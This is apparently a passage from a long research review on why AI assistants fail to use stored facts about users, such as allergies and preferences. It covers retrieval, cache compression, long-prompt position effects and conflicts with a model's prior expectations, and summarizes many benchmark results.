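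Selecting attributes for each request can still work better than using the same ones every time. *EXACT* (2026) finds the most similar request in the user's history and reuses the attributes that suited it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 65.1 on a set of summaries that people had compared, while a fixed set of attributes scored 57.4.

The software can also rewrite the user's message before searching. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a user's message is often a poor search query. For example, "Why did that crash?" should retrieve a log from two sessions ago but contains almost nothing that identifies it. OpenAI's search can shorten "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" to "primary office building height". In *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026), a language model first analyzes what the question involves,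 then writes a new query, a list of keywords or both.

Rewriting a question before searching can make the results worse if the rewrite ignores who is asking. *Personalize Before Retrieve* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested five general rewriting methods on questions about invented users. Searching with the original questions found 40.0% of the relevant text in the top five results. Four of the methods found less. One of these four drafts a plausible answer and searches for similar text, and it found 34.4%. A plausible answer for the average person probably resembles nothing in a particular user's history. The paper's own method, which drafts the query from the user's past messages, found 45.3%.

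That improvement came on questions such as "How would you describe my dietary preferences?", which already name the subject. "Suggest a Thai dish" doesn't mention diet, so rewriting helps only if the model adds a search for allergies. For food, a developer could require that search every time. Such rules are much harder to write for less obvious connections, such as when a cat owner asks about lilies, which are toxic to cats.

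### Memory compressed before the question arrives

An assistant can lose a fact even when it doesn't run a search. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that run on a phone or other small device and keep one long conversation going. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation, such an assistant stores the model's intermediate calculations for each earlier token in a key-value cache. The cache grows with every message, and the software has to delete parts of it when the device runs short of memory.

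The study tested only this kind of compression, known as cache eviction, and kept 20% of the cache. It did not test written summaries or searches of a memory store, so its results do not describe ChatGPT's profile. In 100 invented conversations, the user mentioned two important facts in passing among everyday requests. The six kinds of facts included drug allergies, medications and emergency contacts.

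With the full cache, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 97% of the facts. After compression, it recalled 0% or 1% with each of five deletion methods. Two of the methods reached 83% and 87% when the software received the final question before choosing what to delete. Earlier tests had allowed this, but a real assistant can't know in advance what the user will ask.

The 20% budget also left little room for the middle of the conversation. A typical conversation took up 161 blocks of cache, and the software could keep 32. It reserved about 25 of those for the opening and the most recent messages, leaving about seven for everything else. The best method ranked the blocks holding the fact between 16th and 59th. Recall recovered only with a larger budget, reaching 43% with 40% of the cache and 96.5% with 80%.

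When the compressed assistant failed, it asked the user for the missing information in 196 of 198 cases, and it never invented a different drug or contact. That is a fairly safe way to fail, but it may depend on the question. Zhu and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it contained the stored detail, so their questions made it easy to tell when that detail was missing, whereas a model asked for a Thai dish can suggest one without detecting that anything is missing.

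One recommendation is to keep important facts in a separate store that the user can inspect. In a simple version, the same model extracted lasting facts and the software put them back in the prompt. This recovered 51% of the facts, and the model had failed to extract the rest.

### Telling a missing fact from an ignored one

To find out whether the allergy never reached the prompt or the model ignored it, developers need a log of the exact text the model received, including the user's profile at that moment. If the allergy is in that text, the search worked and the fault lies in how the model read or weighed it. If it is missing, developers also need the search query, the candidates and their scores. The fix depends on whether the fact ranked sixth when only the top five were included, was never stored, or was missed because the model never called its search tool.

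Li and colleagues used a check of this kind. A language model judged whether each prompt contained the needed fact, without seeing the reply. The check also showed that some replies were correct even though the prompt lacked the fact. With plain MiniLM search, the fact reached the prompt in one of the 125 tasks, yet 12 replies counted as correct, perhaps because some warnings make sense for any user.

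The log is needed even if the assistant correctly answers "What am I allergic to?", because that question closely resembles the stored fact, which makes the fact easy to retrieve. One of the six memory systems answered all 125 such questions correctly but delivered the fact to the prompt only 15 times when the request was indirect.

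## When user context improves the answer

A stored fact about the user can improve an answer only if different users should get different answers. Bangkok is the capital of Thailand whoever asks, so stored facts about the user can't make that answer more correct. The best Thai dish to cook tonight depends on the person, because some people can't eat peanuts.

### The value of a fact

Suppose that one user in ten is allergic to peanuts, and that a suggestion scores 1 if it suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. Pad thai suits the nine users who can eat peanuts but not the tenth. A green curry suits the tenth user and 80% of the others. Without information about the user, an assistant does best by suggesting pad thai to everyone, which averages 0.90, compared with 0.82 for curry. If the prompt includes the user's allergy, the assistant can suggest curry to the tenth user and pad thai to the rest,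 which raises the average to 1.00. Only the tenth user benefits, because the other nine get pad thai either way.

The same calculation works for any fact:

V = Σᵤ p(u) · maxₐ s(a, u) − maxₐ Σᵤ p(u) · s(a, u)

Here u is a type of user, p(u) is the share of users of that type, and s(a, u) is the score of answer a for that type. The first term uses the best answer for each type, and the second uses the best single answer for everyone. If one answer is best for every type, the terms are equal and knowing the fact does not improve the score. V is never negative, but it assumes the assistant uses the fact perfectly. Real models sometimes misuse facts, so the measured change can be negative.

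The value of user context also depends on how bad each mistake is. If serving peanuts to an allergic user scores −10 instead of 0, pad thai for everyone averages −0.1, and curry becomes the better default. Knowing who is allergic is then worth 0.18, and the whole gain goes to the nine users who aren't, because they can have pad thai instead of curry. In risky areas, user context may help partly by letting the assistant be less cautious with people who don't need the caution.

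An average score can hide whether user context helps the people who need it. Suppose one user in ten has a peanut allergy, and an assistant without that fact answers only the other nine correctly. If the allergy reaches the prompt in 72% of the cases where it matters, and the model always uses it, the average rises from 90% to 97.2%, but 28% of allergic users still get peanuts. If stored facts fixed the answer for the allergic user but spoiled it for one of the other nine, the average would stay at 90%. And if only one user in a thousand had the allergy, the fact would add a tenth of a point, too little to notice in a test of a few hundred questions. A useful evaluation therefore includes a separate score for the users whose right answer depends on the fact.

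### Predicting a user's own choices

In some tasks, the right answer is what the user actually did. LaMP, a dataset that Salemi and colleagues published in 2024, helped establish this kind of test. Its tasks require models to classify or write text for a particular user. Mok, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants* that none of these tasks is conversational. Success on them is only indirect evidence that an assistant can give better advice.

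*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from the records of a video and livestream platform where people can also shop. Each of its 5,648 cases ends with a purchase. The user's earlier activity covers up to 60 days and averages 187 interactions, including 18 orders. The model receives part of this history, a search the user typed, and about 14 products the user looked at before buying one of them. At least nine of the rejected products are in the same category as the purchase. The model must rank the purchased product first.

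Each case has two versions of the search. The vague version is the earliest search that fits the purchase, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day). The specific version is the last search before the purchase, such as "oversized long-sleeve".

A random guess would pick the item the user bought about 7% of the time. Adding 60 records from the user's history raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 23.8% to 25.6% with the vague search and from 33.4% to 37.4% with the specific one. Qwen3-235B, an open model, improved from 21.2% to 22.7% with the vague search and from 30.4% to 35.8% with the specific one. The newer GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.2.

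These gains are small partly because the task is hard. On a sample of 100 cases, people given summaries of the histories picked the purchased product only 34% of the time from the vague search and 40% from the specific one, compared with 25% and 38% for GPT-5.2. Purchases also depend on things outside the history, such as which products the platform displayed most prominently. But the language models left some useful information unused. UniSAR's score on the vague searches rose from 14.1% to 25.9% when this recommendation model, trained on past searches and purchases, had the history.

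The choice of rival products matters even more. When Yang and colleagues replaced the products the user had considered with random ones, GPT-5.2's score on vague searches rose from 25.6% to 95.9%. Most random products don't fit the search, so the model can rule them out without any facts about the user. A test that uses them mostly measures whether the model understood the search.

When adding a user's history raises a score, the extra text might have helped for reasons unrelated to the user. To check this, Yang and colleagues ran a swap test, replacing the real history with one of equal length from a different user. They kept the search and the products the same in 500 cases and had each model choose between the product the user bought and one rejected product at a time. The table shows how often each model chose the purchased product.

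| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.3% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| Another user's history | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Search only | 68.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% |

The user's own history added 10 to 12 points, while another user's history left scores about the same as with no history, or slightly lower. This is good evidence that the models used information about the particular user. The gain is larger than in the main test, where the purchase was compared with about thirteen alternatives at once.

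### Advice whose safety depends on the person

Advice can't be checked against a purchase record, so studies ask judges to score each reply for a particular user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) show how much the judge's information matters. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money, with no facts about the person asking. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable users had several compounding problems, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

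A language model acting as a judge then scored the replies for safety from 1 to 7. Without a user profile, it gave them about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it gave the same replies about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the scores were 5 to 6. A single average for all users would hide this difference. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

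They then added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. This made little difference for users with low vulnerability, but raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4. As in the peanut example, most of the gain went to the people whom the standard answer serves badly. Even with five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users stayed about a point below those the judge gave without a profile.

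Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, found a larger improvement. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, relationships and money. In one scenario, the user asks, "Should I leave my partner of 5 years even though I still love them?" The attached profile gives up to ten attributes, such as the user's age (23) and emotional state (anxiety). Six models answered each question with and without the profile. The profile raised the average score from 2.79 to 4.00 out of 5, and every model improved.

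Part of that gain comes from how the replies were scored. Wu and colleagues rated them on sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit to the user's situation, and a model without the profile can hardly do well on fit. But fit probably doesn't explain the whole gain. If the three scores count equally, fit alone would have had to rise by 3.6 points on a 1-to-5 scale to produce it.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later benchmark that adds images. For example, a user with a nut allergy might send a photo of baklava and ask about having it for lunch. The benchmark has 5,181 scenarios in 12 areas. Without the user's profile, none of the eight models averaged more than 2.6 out of 5 in any area, and they answered directly 86% to 99% of the time instead of asking for the missing information. All eight did better with the profile.

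Sun and colleagues had a language model write each profile to make a generic answer as risky as possible, so nearly every user in the test is like the tenth user in the peanut example. The result shows that facts can help such people a great deal, but it doesn't show how often missing context makes an answer unsafe for real users.

Having the profile doesn't guarantee a safe reply either. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models by giving them a user's profile with a request that would be harmless for most people but risky for that user, such as a pregnant user's order for beer. The models refused 18.6% of these requests on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. These models are now old, and the test counted only refusals as safe, so a reply that answered with a warning would probably have counted as unsafe.

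### Health questions and medical records

A Google study, *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests user context on more ordinary questions. The researchers collected 2,257 health queries from web searches, templates based on chatbot conversations, and questions that patients had asked their care teams, and matched them with real, de-identified medical records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each query three times: without the record, with a summary of the patient's demographics, conditions and medications, and with full clinical notes averaging over 10,000 words.

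Clinicians who could see the full record rated the answers to 95 of the queries on a scale from −1 to 1. Average helpfulness was 0.13 without the record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. The difference between the summary and the full notes was not statistically significant. Actionability also rose from 0.61 without the record to 0.85 with the summary.

One query was about the clinical significance of tachycardia, a fast heart rate. The general answer defined it and listed possible causes, which would be enough for many people. But this patient's record showed persistent tachycardia, weight loss and chronic fatigue, so with the record, the model could point out that the fast heart rate might help explain the other symptoms.

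The clinicians found no significant difference in safety or accuracy. Agreement with medical consensus was already 0.90 without the record, which left little room for improvement. The answers given without the record were mostly correct but less useful to the particular patient. Because the researchers matched queries with records by plausibility, the study doesn't show whether the people who asked the original questions would have found the answers more helpful.

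The record also introduced some errors. In response to a query about treating skin redness, the model considered only conditions related to those in the patient's summary and did not clearly tell the patient to see a doctor. The clinicians considered this potentially harmful. In response to another query, about mammogram results that were missing from the summary, the model made up the results. With the full notes, it reported that the results weren't there.

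### Continuing tasks and answers under constraints

The need for context is more obvious when a user returns to earlier work. *DynamicMem* (2026), a memory benchmark, includes a task to write a reminder for a user who has just poured coffee at 9:15 on a Sunday. The right reminder is about the budget review the user does at 9:30 in the home office, which a model could only guess without stored facts.

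Constraints are a less extreme case, because a general answer may happen to satisfy them. In Li and colleagues' tasks, such as the request for macarons, about 10% of replies counted as correct when the needed fact almost never reached the prompt, which gives a rough baseline. When the researchers put the fact in the prompt directly, 84% were correct. This 74-point gap is close to the most that a fact can add, because they chose tasks in which the fact would change the answer.

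Real users can also supply a missing constraint themselves. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its test through a simulated user who keeps adding information until a reply meets the user's preferences. In such a conversation, assistants with and without stored facts may both eventually reach a good answer, but memory leaves the user with less to explain. Follow-up messages don't help with a constraint the user never thinks to mention, such as owning a cat when asking about lilies.

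### When a gain is likely

Together, these studies support three conditions for a gain. The question has to leave something open that the stored fact can settle. If the user asks for a Thai dish without peanuts, a stored peanut allergy adds nothing. But a vaguer question doesn't always make user context more useful. In *APeB*, adding the user's history raised GPT-5.2's score by 4.0 points on specific searches and only 1.8 on vague ones. A specific search such as "oversized long-sleeve" still leaves about fourteen products to choose from, and it indicates which past purchases are relevant. With a vague search such as "campus ootd", the model first has to work out what kind of product the user wants. Having a model rewrite the vague search using the history raised the share of correct top choices by an average of 1.7 points across eight models.

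The fact also has to be relevant to the decision. Wu and colleagues found that some user attributes improved safety scores more than others. A system that selected which attributes to ask about raised the average score from 2.86 to 3.77 with 2.7 questions per user. This was about three-quarters of the gain from the full profile, although the two comparisons start from slightly different baselines. More text of the same kind often adds little. Increasing the history in *APeB* from 60 records to 240 slightly lowered the scores of both models tested. Similarly, the clinicians judged full clinical notes no more helpful to patients than a summary.

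Finally, the fact should be current and explicit. An automatic grader found problems with how the model handled time in 2.8% of the answers that used the medical summary and 5.7% of those that used the full notes. In some, the model treated discontinued medications as current. Sayres and colleagues describe a question about aftercare for a skin biopsy, which the model answered using a biopsy from three years earlier, although the patient had probably had a more recent one. Preferences can change faster than medical histories. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal agents, includes an invented user who switches from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March and later stops eating pork. An agent that relies on the older preference can get a simple delivery order wrong.

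The evidence is more mixed on whether it helps to state preferences explicitly. When Yang and colleagues replaced raw shopping histories with written statements of the user's preferences, Qwen3-235B improved from 22.9% to 24.8% and GPT-4.1-mini from 23.2% to 24.4%, but GPT-5.2 stayed at about 25%. The stronger model may have inferred the same preferences from the raw records, or the written statements may have left out details it needed.

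Inference is harder when the evidence is scattered and keeps changing. In *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) hid people's routines, goals and constraints in invented mobile app records. They tested whether lower-cost models suited to personal agents could track changes over time, recognize broader patterns and decide which actions a user's constraints allowed. Accuracy on these tasks was below 60%, and the models were right in all three repeated runs on fewer than 10% of the cases.

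## Facts lost in a long or crowded prompt

Even when the peanut allergy is in the prompt, the model has to pick it out from the profile, the retrieved entries and the conversation so far. Together these can run to thousands of words, and the allergy may take up five of them. Whether the fact changes the reply can depend on the length of the prompt, the fact's position and the amount of similar text around it.

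### How attention spreads over a prompt

To produce each new token, a language model draws on the tokens before it and weights some more heavily than others, a step called attention. In simplified form, each earlier token i gets a score sᵢ for its relevance at that point, and its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights add up to 1, so each added token reduces the weight on the others. Suppose the word "peanuts" scores 8 and every other token scores 0. Among 1,000 other tokens, "peanuts" gets 75% of the weight, but among 100,000 it gets only 3%. Similar text can have a comparable effect in a short prompt. If nine of the 1,000 other tokens also scored 8, perhaps because they name other foods, "peanuts" would get only 10%. A real model repeats this step many times with different scores, and training can make the scores sharper, so a fact in a long prompt isn't necessarily lost.

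Position also affects attention scores. According to *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), tokens at the very start and end of a prompt tend to get a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

### Position effects from 2023 to 2026

Nelson Liu and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2023 with their paper "Lost in the Middle". They asked models questions about sets of documents, and the models did best when the relevant information was near the beginning or end of the prompt.

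Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) mathematically derives models' weakness in the middle of a prompt from the design of the network, before any training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the original paper, traces the weakness to the training data. Some tasks require information from far back and others require the most recent text, and a model that learns to do both becomes weaker in between.

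Newer models have largely stopped losing facts in long prompts when the task is simple recall. In a "needle in a haystack" test, the model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. *TimeStampEval* (2025) states that Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, found only 27% of such sentences, while OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 found all of them anywhere in a million tokens. But in these tests the model is asked for the hidden sentence directly, as when a user asks an assistant, "What am I allergic to?"

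Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, gave nine models a harder test, placing a math word problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt and filling the rest with solved problems, unsolved problems, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems as filler, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash got 96% right when the problem came last and 8% when it was in the middle. Newer models did much better. Moving the problem from the end to the middle changed the scores of GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 by no more than 4 points, although MiMo-V2.5-Pro still lost 32 points.

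Even the newer models did worse with unsolved problems around the target, and all four lost between 16 and 56 points when it moved to the middle. Unrelated prose did much less harm. Three of the five older models stayed within 4 points at every length, and only the small Qwen 2.5-7B had a large, statistically clear drop. When the older models got a problem in the middle wrong, 76% of their answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems.

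By analogy, an allergy may be easier to miss among forty other food preferences than among forty messages about spreadsheets. The analogy is loose because Zhang and colleagues moved the whole question, and a model given dozens of unsolved problems may be unable to tell which one to solve. In an assistant, the user's question normally comes last and only the fact is buried. The study also had only 50 problems per condition.

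Position probably matters less in ordinary retrieval. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that its effect there is marginal, because the same bias also affects the distracting passages. Some models favour the start of the prompt and others the end, and the pattern changes with prompt length, so developers have to measure it for the model they use.

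### PrefEval: a preference, unrelated conversation, then a question

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, tested whether models lose user context in long prompts. Their benchmark, PrefEval, has 1,000 user preferences, each paired with a later question, on 20 topics such as travel, shopping and pets. In one example, a user who has mentioned disliking jazz later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans, where a standard answer would include jazz clubs. Between the preference and the question, the researchers inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated turns from real chatbot conversations.

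Each preference comes in three forms: stated in one sentence, revealed by the user's choice among options, and mentioned once in a longer conversation about something else. The scores below are for the first form, and the other two were generally harder. Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether each reply followed the preference, and a manual check of 200 judgements found errors in 5%.

Accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five turns of unrelated conversation. After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, the six main models averaged between 10% and 17%. The two Claude models tested at 300 turns averaged about 8%.

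Length can't explain most of the early drop in accuracy, because the models could still find the preference. Zhao and colleagues added one sentence after the question, asking the model to consider the earlier discussion and give an answer "consistent with my preference". This reminder raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy after ten turns from 13% to 99%. The table shows the model's results with each method.

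| Method, with Claude 3 Sonnet | 10 turns (3,000 tokens) | 70 turns (23,000 tokens) | 300 turns (100,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 13.4% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| One-sentence reminder | 99.0% | 86.8% | 54.9% |
| Five retrieved exchanges | 92.2% | 77.7% | 69.8% |
| Model criticizes and revises its reply | 93.3% | 63.1% | 21.6% |
| Five worked examples with reasoning | 79.2% | 34.1% | 25.6% |

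The reminder row shows the effect of length more clearly, because asking the model to use the preference removes much of the first problem. Accuracy still falls by 44 points as the conversation grows.

The reminder beat the two more elaborate kinds of prompting on most models. Llama 3 70B was an exception, scoring 46% after ten turns with the reminder and 87% when it criticized and revised its own reply. Zhao and colleagues conclude that retrieval did best on most models, but its advantage appeared mainly in longer conversations. After ten turns, three of the six models did better with retrieval and three with the reminder. After 300 turns, both Claude models did better with retrieval. The retrieval prompt also included a reminder to follow any relevant preferences.

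Zhao and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. The reply could break the preference without mentioning it, follow an invented preference, acknowledge the right preference and then contradict it, or give no useful recommendation. Without the added prompts, nearly all failures after ten turns were of the first type. The prompts reduced those failures but introduced some of the other types. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, often declined to answer because it could not find the preference.

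Adding more preferences to the conversation, even about other topics, made Claude 3 Sonnet follow the first one more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model treats all the preferences as constraints when there are several. Extra facts about the user may therefore affect the model differently from the same amount of unrelated chat.

### How later models do

PrefEval's published results stop at models from 2024, but they include an early sign of improvement. On restaurant questions after 300 turns, GPT-4o scored 23% with the reminder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 98%, the same as after ten turns. Without the reminder, it scored 14%, so reasoning helped it find the preference in a long prompt, but not reliably unless it was reminded.

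*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on later models. It tested seven, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the preferences of 100 invented users, with conversations of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. In the long-context tests, users revealed each preference over several sessions without ever stating it outright. For example, a user might agree to try the gym, later report that it was hard to keep up, and finally say how much they enjoyed a dance class.

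Scores for noticing and following preferences fell as the conversation grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They fell more steeply for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, probably because the other models made little use of preferences even in short conversations. Guo and colleagues also compared two 142,000-token prompts. Scores were lower when most of the unrelated conversation came after the preferences than when it was mixed in among them, so the distance between a preference and the question matters as well as the total length.

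### Separating length from distraction

Unrelated conversation both lengthens a prompt and gives the model other things to attend to. To separate these effects, Du, Tian and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and changed only the filler in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They put the evidence first and the question last, and filled the space between with essays or blanks. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list, math word problems, multiple-choice questions and coding.

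They also checked whether the models could still read the evidence by having them copy it out. With multiple-choice questions extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied the text exactly for 970 of 1,000 questions, yet its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Extending the questions with blank space instead of essays usually reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

In one version of the experiment, Du and colleagues blocked attention to the filler, so the model could draw only on the evidence and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 blocked tokens. Competition for attention can't explain this drop, because the filler received none. The distance between the evidence and the question isn't the full explanation either, because accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B when the researchers put blank filler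 first and the evidence right before the question. They connect the losses to training, which may give models less practice with positions deep in a long prompt.

Larger models held up better. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly, while on math problems GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. All of these models are now old.

On one test, the strongest recent models lose almost no accuracy when the prompt is long. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 invented users, averaging 163,000 tokens per user. During that time, life events change some of the users' preferences. For example, one user who liked open-ended philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks, but mentions only the new job. The model must choose which of five replies suits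 the user now.

Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them only the relevant conversations, typically about 5,300 tokens. Removing nearly all the filler did not help. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, compared with 28.5% on the full history, and Gemini scored 58.0%, compared with 63.5%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini. The models had the evidence but had not inferred the change from it.

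These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Longer prompts seriously hurt the performance of small models and most models from 2024. The best models of late 2026 probably won't miss a fact that the user states plainly in a prompt of this size, but they may fail to use one they have to infer, even in a short prompt.

### A short retrieved context against the full history

If filler does harm, a memory system that retrieves a small part of the history could answer better than a model that reads all of it. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026) reports such a result for Engram, a memory engine that extracts short facts from conversations and marks old ones as out of date when new ones replace them. The test was LongMemEval, which has 500 questions, each with about 50 past conversations.

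Engram gave the answering model about 9,600 tokens per question, made up of extracted facts, the best search matches, two passages of original conversation and 28 session summaries. The model answered 83.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 73.2% when it was given the full history of about 79,000 tokens. With Engram, it correctly answered 81 questions that it missed with the full history, and missed 29 that it answered correctly with the full history, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

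However, a third version casts doubt on the paper's title. When Wang put the extracted facts above the entire history, the model scored 83.4%, about the same as with the short context. If the filler had caused the errors, adding it back should have brought them back. The gain apparently came from extracting and updating the facts. For example, with the full history alone, the model gave an old running time of 26 minutes 30 seconds, but with the short context it gave the current 27 minutes 45 seconds. Cutting the rest of the history reduced the number of tokens by seven-eighths but didn't improve accuracy.

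Wang built Engram alone and offers it under both commercial and open-source licences. Engram is easier to sell if retrieval is more accurate than the full history, not just cheaper. Wang also tuned the search settings with the same evaluation software, which may favour Engram. However, Wang used the benchmark's official grading prompts and published every answer, so others can check the result. The result comes from one run with one answering model, on a benchmark whose questions usually resemble the conversations that answer them, as Okite and colleagues showed.

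Retrieval can do worse than the full history when the relevant message doesn't resemble the question. Li and colleagues tested this on the changed preferences in HorizonBench by replacing the history with the ten best-matching turns, and accuracy fell for all five models. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 52.1% to 42.2% with keyword search and to about 40% with embeddings. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event behind the change for only 18.5% of the questions, compared with 22.1% expected from a random selection of the same size. For example, a message about becoming a chief executive doesn't look relevant to a question about whether it is better to be respected or liked.

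### What helps at this step

The simplest fix is to insert fewer entries, but its effect depends on which entries remain. When Zhao and colleagues retrieved ten exchanges instead of five, the prompt included the right preference more often, but the model did not follow it more often. The extra exchanges may have distracted the model enough to cancel the benefit.

Developers can also put the important text near the question. In the math test, Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, all nine models scored within 4 points of their results with the problem only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested recovered fully, and the other two stayed 10 and 12 points lower. Repeating the problem in the middle helped much less reliably. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to repeat a user's allergy just before a question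 about food, although this experiment did not test user facts. Du and colleagues put the evidence right before the question, and their result suggests that placement alone won't fully remove the effect of length in smaller models.

For GPT-5 at 142,000 tokens, Guo and colleagues found that a one-sentence reminder helped about as much as worked examples or retrieval, making it the most efficient option. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval did best. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite already did better with retrieval at 142,000. Every test ended with a question to which a preference applied, so the results couldn't show whether a reminder also makes models use preferences where they don't apply.

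Another option is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then answer in a new, short prompt that contains only that copy. Du and colleagues report that this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on math problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which had lost less accuracy, gained up to 4 points on a set of document questions. The method depends on the copy being complete. In HorizonBench, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon took notes on the relevant conversations, with an instruction to record changed preferences, and then answered from the notes. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58.0% to 42.0%, probably because the notes left out details the models needed to infer the new preference.

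Training can help too. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 80% of PrefEval's topics and tested it on the rest. Without any reminder, the trained model followed preferences better than the untrained model had with retrieval. The benefits of training with ten turns of unrelated conversation carried over to conversations of 70 turns. The trained model gave more attention to the part of the prompt that contained the preference, by up to 5% in the examples they examined.

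## Facts that compete with what the model already expects

A model can find the user's peanut allergy in its prompt and still suggest pad thai, because pad thai was already a very likely answer. Each word of a reply depends on both the prompt and what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge), and the two can favour different answers.

### How an expectation outweighs a sentence

Suppose that, without any facts about the user, a model is 20 times as likely to suggest pad thai as green curry. If adding "User is allergic to peanuts" to the prompt shifts the odds towards curry by a factor of ten, pad thai is still twice as likely. If the model had started at 5 to 1, the same shift would have made curry twice as likely as pad thai.

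On a logarithmic scale, the two influences add up:

log [p(a | q, c) / p(b | q, c)] = log [p(a | q) / p(b | q)] + Δ

Here q is the question, c is the inserted fact, a and b are two possible answers, and Δ is the shift that the fact produces. The model doesn't calculate these terms separately, but anyone who can read its probabilities can measure the starting preference without the fact, then add the fact and measure the change, which is Δ.

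In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) made this measurement on small models they trained themselves. Their QueryLM models learned from web text with search queries and results inserted. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on ordinary text, using about the same amount of computing. They then fine-tuned both kinds on conversations that included searches.

For the test, they took 1,000 facts from the training documents, such as Einstein's birth in 1879. Another model edited the passage supporting each fact so that it gave a plausible but false value, such as 1889. The score is

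log p(true value) − log p(false value)

A positive score means that the model gave the true value a higher probability, and each 0.7 corresponds to a factor of about two.

| Model | No passage | True passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 million parameters | 0.17 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| Ordinary, 3.3 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| QueryLM, 400 million parameters | 0.12 | 0.63 | −1.46 |
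| QueryLM, 3.3 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.78 | −0.93 |

With the altered passage, all four models favoured the false value on average, so the text usually outweighed what they had learned. The larger ordinary model started with a stronger preference for the true value, and the passage shifted it less, by 0.95 compared with 1.24 for the smaller one. The margins of error are nearly 0.2, so this is only weak evidence that context shifts larger models less. QueryLM shifted more than the ordinary model at both sizes.

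The format of the evidence also mattered. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary models had never seen search results in the middle of a text. When Ponkshe and colleagues moved the true passage from just before the fact to the start of the text, the largest ordinary model's score rose from 0.48 to 0.89, matching QueryLM's. A model may therefore underuse a stored fact partly because the fact appears in an unfamiliar form.

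Much larger commercial models don't always follow the text either. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a statement to assume, then a yes-or-no question on which guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was at least 90% when the statement agreed with general knowledge, such as rain causing flooding, but fell to near 50% when the statement contradicted it. In one contradictory case, the models had to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then judge whether it helps cacti grow. The basic prompt invited them to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which may have encouraged answers from general knowledge.

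### The typical user as a rival

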